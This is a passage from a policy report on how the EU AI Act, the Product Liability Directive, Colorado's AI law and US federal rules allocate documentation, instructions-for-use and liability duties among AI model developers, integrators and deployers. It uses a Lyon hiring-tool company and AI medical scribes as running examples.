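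The Lyon company builds on a model instead of repurposing a finished system, so a different part of Article 25 matters more to it. That part requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The agreement has to enable the provider to comply fully with the Act, so a contract that only lists forbidden uses would not be enough. The 2026 regulation explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies, so a developer can no longer argue that the rule covers only finished systems and tools.

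The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to cover testing, failure modes, model updates and audit rights in these contracts. Terms on updates are especially important to the Lyon company because its accuracy figures would go out of date if the developer replaced the model. A small integrator may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may recommend template contract terms, but developers do not have to use them.

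Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence do not need written agreements, unless they are publishing a general-purpose model. A developer that gives away a general-purpose model may therefore be exempt from documenting it under Article 53 but still need a written agreement with each company that puts it into a high-risk system. It is hard to see how that would work when anyone can download the model anonymously. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that may clarify this. The Norwegian students would not have needed written agreements, because their detector performs a single task. OpenAI's Whisper, which only transcribes and translates speech, would probably fall under the exception too.

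### Instructions that the employer has to follow

The Lyon company must supply instructions for use with its hiring tool. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, these must state the tool's intended purpose, the accuracy it achieved in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy. They must also cover risks from foreseeable misuse, how people should supervise the tool and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

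This comes close to a drug label, and it solves part of the problem with model cards. If the developer has warned that its model performs poorly on Finnish text, and the hiring tool has the same weakness, the Lyon company cannot lawfully omit it. If the company has fixed the weakness and tested the result, it can report its own test figure instead.

Unlike a drug label, the instructions do not need a regulator's approval. Makers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, but they must register each tool in a public EU database and include its instructions. Rivals, journalists and job applicants will then be able to compare the instructions with the advertising.

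The accuracy figure may also mean less than it seems to. Unlike a transcript, a ranking of 200 applicants for a receptionist's job can't be checked against an agreed correct answer. The Lyon company might measure how often its tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but a high score could then mean that the tool has copied their prejudices. Article 13 requires the company to state the measure it used, so the hotel chain can at least ask whether it is a sensible one.

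The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the hotel chain to use the tool according to the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the tool works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the chain has reason to think the tool poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authorities.

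These duties are stricter than those on a doctor, who may depart from a drug label when the patient's condition justifies it. They directly address limitations that users disregard, but a trained recruiter can still approve every shortlist without reviewing it, and the Act sets no minimum time per candidate. Someone who checked the logs might notice the habit if the recruiter had accepted hundreds of rankings within seconds.

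The hotel chain must tell applicants that it uses the tool on them, and a rejected applicant can ask it to explain the tool's part in the decision. But it does not have to give applicants the instructions, so one who writes in Finnish may never learn that the maker knew the tool was worse at Finnish, unless they think to look in the database.

### What the Act does about advertising

None of these duties directly forbids the Lyon company from claiming more in its advertising than the developer told it, but its advertising can affect its other obligations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose partly by what the provider says in "promotional or sales materials and statements".

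The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies this definition strictly. A company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or overall presentation promote them. A system presented as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the company consistently excludes high-risk uses. The rules would apply to a chatbot seller whose terms forbid ranking job applicants but whose website shows a recruiter using the chatbot to rank them. The Commission opened the draft to public comment on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The guidelines would not bind courts.

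This approach works well when a seller exaggerates the range of uses. Suppose the Lyon company has tested its tool only in French and English but advertises it for all 24 official EU languages. Those languages become part of the intended purpose, so the company has to either test the tool in them and report its accuracy or narrow the advertisement.

The approach is much weaker when a seller exaggerates reliability. If the instructions give an accuracy of 85% and a salesperson promises 99%, the intended purpose is the same, and the Act has no separate rule against the promise. Older EU law on misleading advertising applies instead. A 2006 directive on advertising to businesses lets national courts or authorities require an advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if it does not, which is similar to the FTC's substantiation requirement. The instructions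 would help show that the promise was inaccurate, because the company would have published the lower figure itself.

### Dates, fines and products outside the rules

Developers have had to document their models since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties for high-risk systems start later because the 2026 regulation postponed them.

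| Company | Main duty | Who can fine it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model for integrators | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2025 |
| Supplier of a part of a high-risk system | Agree in writing what help it will give | National authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Write accurate instructions | National authorities, or the AI Office in some cases | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
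| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions and supervise the system | National authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The 2027 date applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and the 2028 date to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The 2026 regulation extended these fines to breaches of Article 25, so a supplier that refuses to make a written agreement now risks a penalty.

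French authorities would supervise the Lyon company. If the model's developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would normally supervise that tool. It could order access to the system, inspect the developer's offices and impose daily penalties until the developer complied, and it would have to publish its decisions.

Enforcement could get complicated when companies blame each other. If the Lyon company's instructions omit a serious weakness, it may say the developer never disclosed the weakness. Only the Commission, not the French authorities, can fine the developer for poor documentation under Article 53. The Lyon company can complain to the AI Office, but it might hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

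Older products may avoid the high-risk duties. The rules apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and new copies of the same system are treated the same way. The Lyon company could therefore launch its tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. But developers retire old models, and replacing the model inside the tool would probably count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

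Several AI products that caused trouble in the United States would fall outside the high-risk rules even if companies sold them in Europe. The Act lists AI that courts use to research the law as high-risk, but not tools such as Lexis+ AI that private lawyers use. Software that only drafts a doctor's notes is probably not a medical device, so a scribe like Nabla's may not be high-risk either. The integrator of such a product would still get documentation from the developer of any general-purpose model it used, but it would not have to write instructions for use under Article 13. Its customers would have no duty under the Act to follow any instructions it did write.

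### Liability when someone is hurt

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate people who are harmed, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets them claim compensation when a defective product causes the harm. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company does not disclose relevant evidence.

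A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use and how the maker presents it, including the labelling and instructions. Advertising can therefore count against a seller. If an integrator promises that its AI scribe never invents a drug, patients can reasonably expect that, and a single invented drug is more likely to make the scribe defective.

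Warnings give a seller limited protection under the European directive. Its introduction states that a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, so a reminder to check every note would not necessarily excuse the maker of an AI scribe that often invents drugs in its notes. The maker is also no less liable when a third party contributed to the harm, such as a doctor who signed the note without reading it. In the United States, by contrast, a drug maker that has adequately warned the doctor has normally met its duty to warn.

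A model inside a larger product counts as a component. An injured patient can sue the integrator, and can also sue the developer if a defect in the model made the whole product defective. Each liable company can owe the patient the full amount, and the companies then settle the shares between themselves. A developer can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the integrator's product design. If the developer had warned that its speech model invents text during silences, and the integrator fed in long silences without a filter, the warning would be good evidence in its defense. The directive therefore gives developers a reason to state limitations clearly and integrators a reason to act on them.

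Integrators cannot use contracts to take away the patient's rights, but they can agree not to recover their costs from a very small software supplier. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that puts it into a commercial product is responsible for the result. A company that sold a product containing a version of the Norwegian students' detector would therefore be responsible for it.

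The directive would not help most people whom the hiring tool treats badly. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover losing a job offer, or losing a court case because a lawyer relied on an invented quotation. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, including discrimination, but abandoned it in 2025.

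### Colorado's shorter chain

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but Colorado passed a similar state law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required developers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about foreseeable uses, known limitations, training data and how they had tested the system. Both developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system.

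That version never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care, but developers must still give deployers information about intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use automated systems for important decisions. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

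A Denver company that sold a hiring tool would count as a developer under this law because it made the tool, and it would have to tell the employer about the tool's limitations. The company that trained the underlying general-purpose model would probably have no duties to the Denver company, since it did not offer the model specifically for hiring. The Denver company may therefore not know about some of the limitations it ought to pass on.

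### Documentation as a condition of sale

The US government has more influence over AI companies when it is the customer. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which instructs federal agencies buying language models to ask for, among other things, the usage policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad output. The memorandum carries out an executive order that is mainly about political bias but also calls for models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty.

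An agency that buys a product from an integrator can insist on seeing documents about the underlying model. A hospital that buys an AI scribe has to ask for them itself, and the seller can refuse. Even when an agency gets the documents, they may describe the model alone, not the product, and its purchasing office may file them without telling the staff who use the product. A company that knowingly gave an agency false documents to win a contract could also face a case under the False Claims Act, as Neurontin's maker did over Medicaid payments.

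A federal health rule goes further by giving users access to the information. Since January 2025, makers of government-certified health-record software have had to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. These include the tool's intended use, uses its maker cautions against, known risks and limitations, and test results. For some of these facts, the software must show when the information is missing.

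The rule covers only certified health-record software, so a hospital that buys a separate AI scribe may get none of this information. The software's maker fills in the entries, and no regulator checks most of the figures before doctors rely on them.

In December 2025, the US health department proposed to withdraw the requirement as part of a wider effort to cut costs for software makers. A reasonable argument against the rule is that few doctors are likely to read 31 entries during a consultation, since they often overlooked a much shorter list of dangers when they prescribed cisapride. But a hospital's purchasing staff have weeks to compare products, and they would lose information that sellers have little reason to provide voluntarily. The department could instead keep the full list for buyers and require the software to show doctors only the limitation that applies to the patient they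 are treating, much as the cisapride alerts did at the hospital McMullin and colleagues studied.
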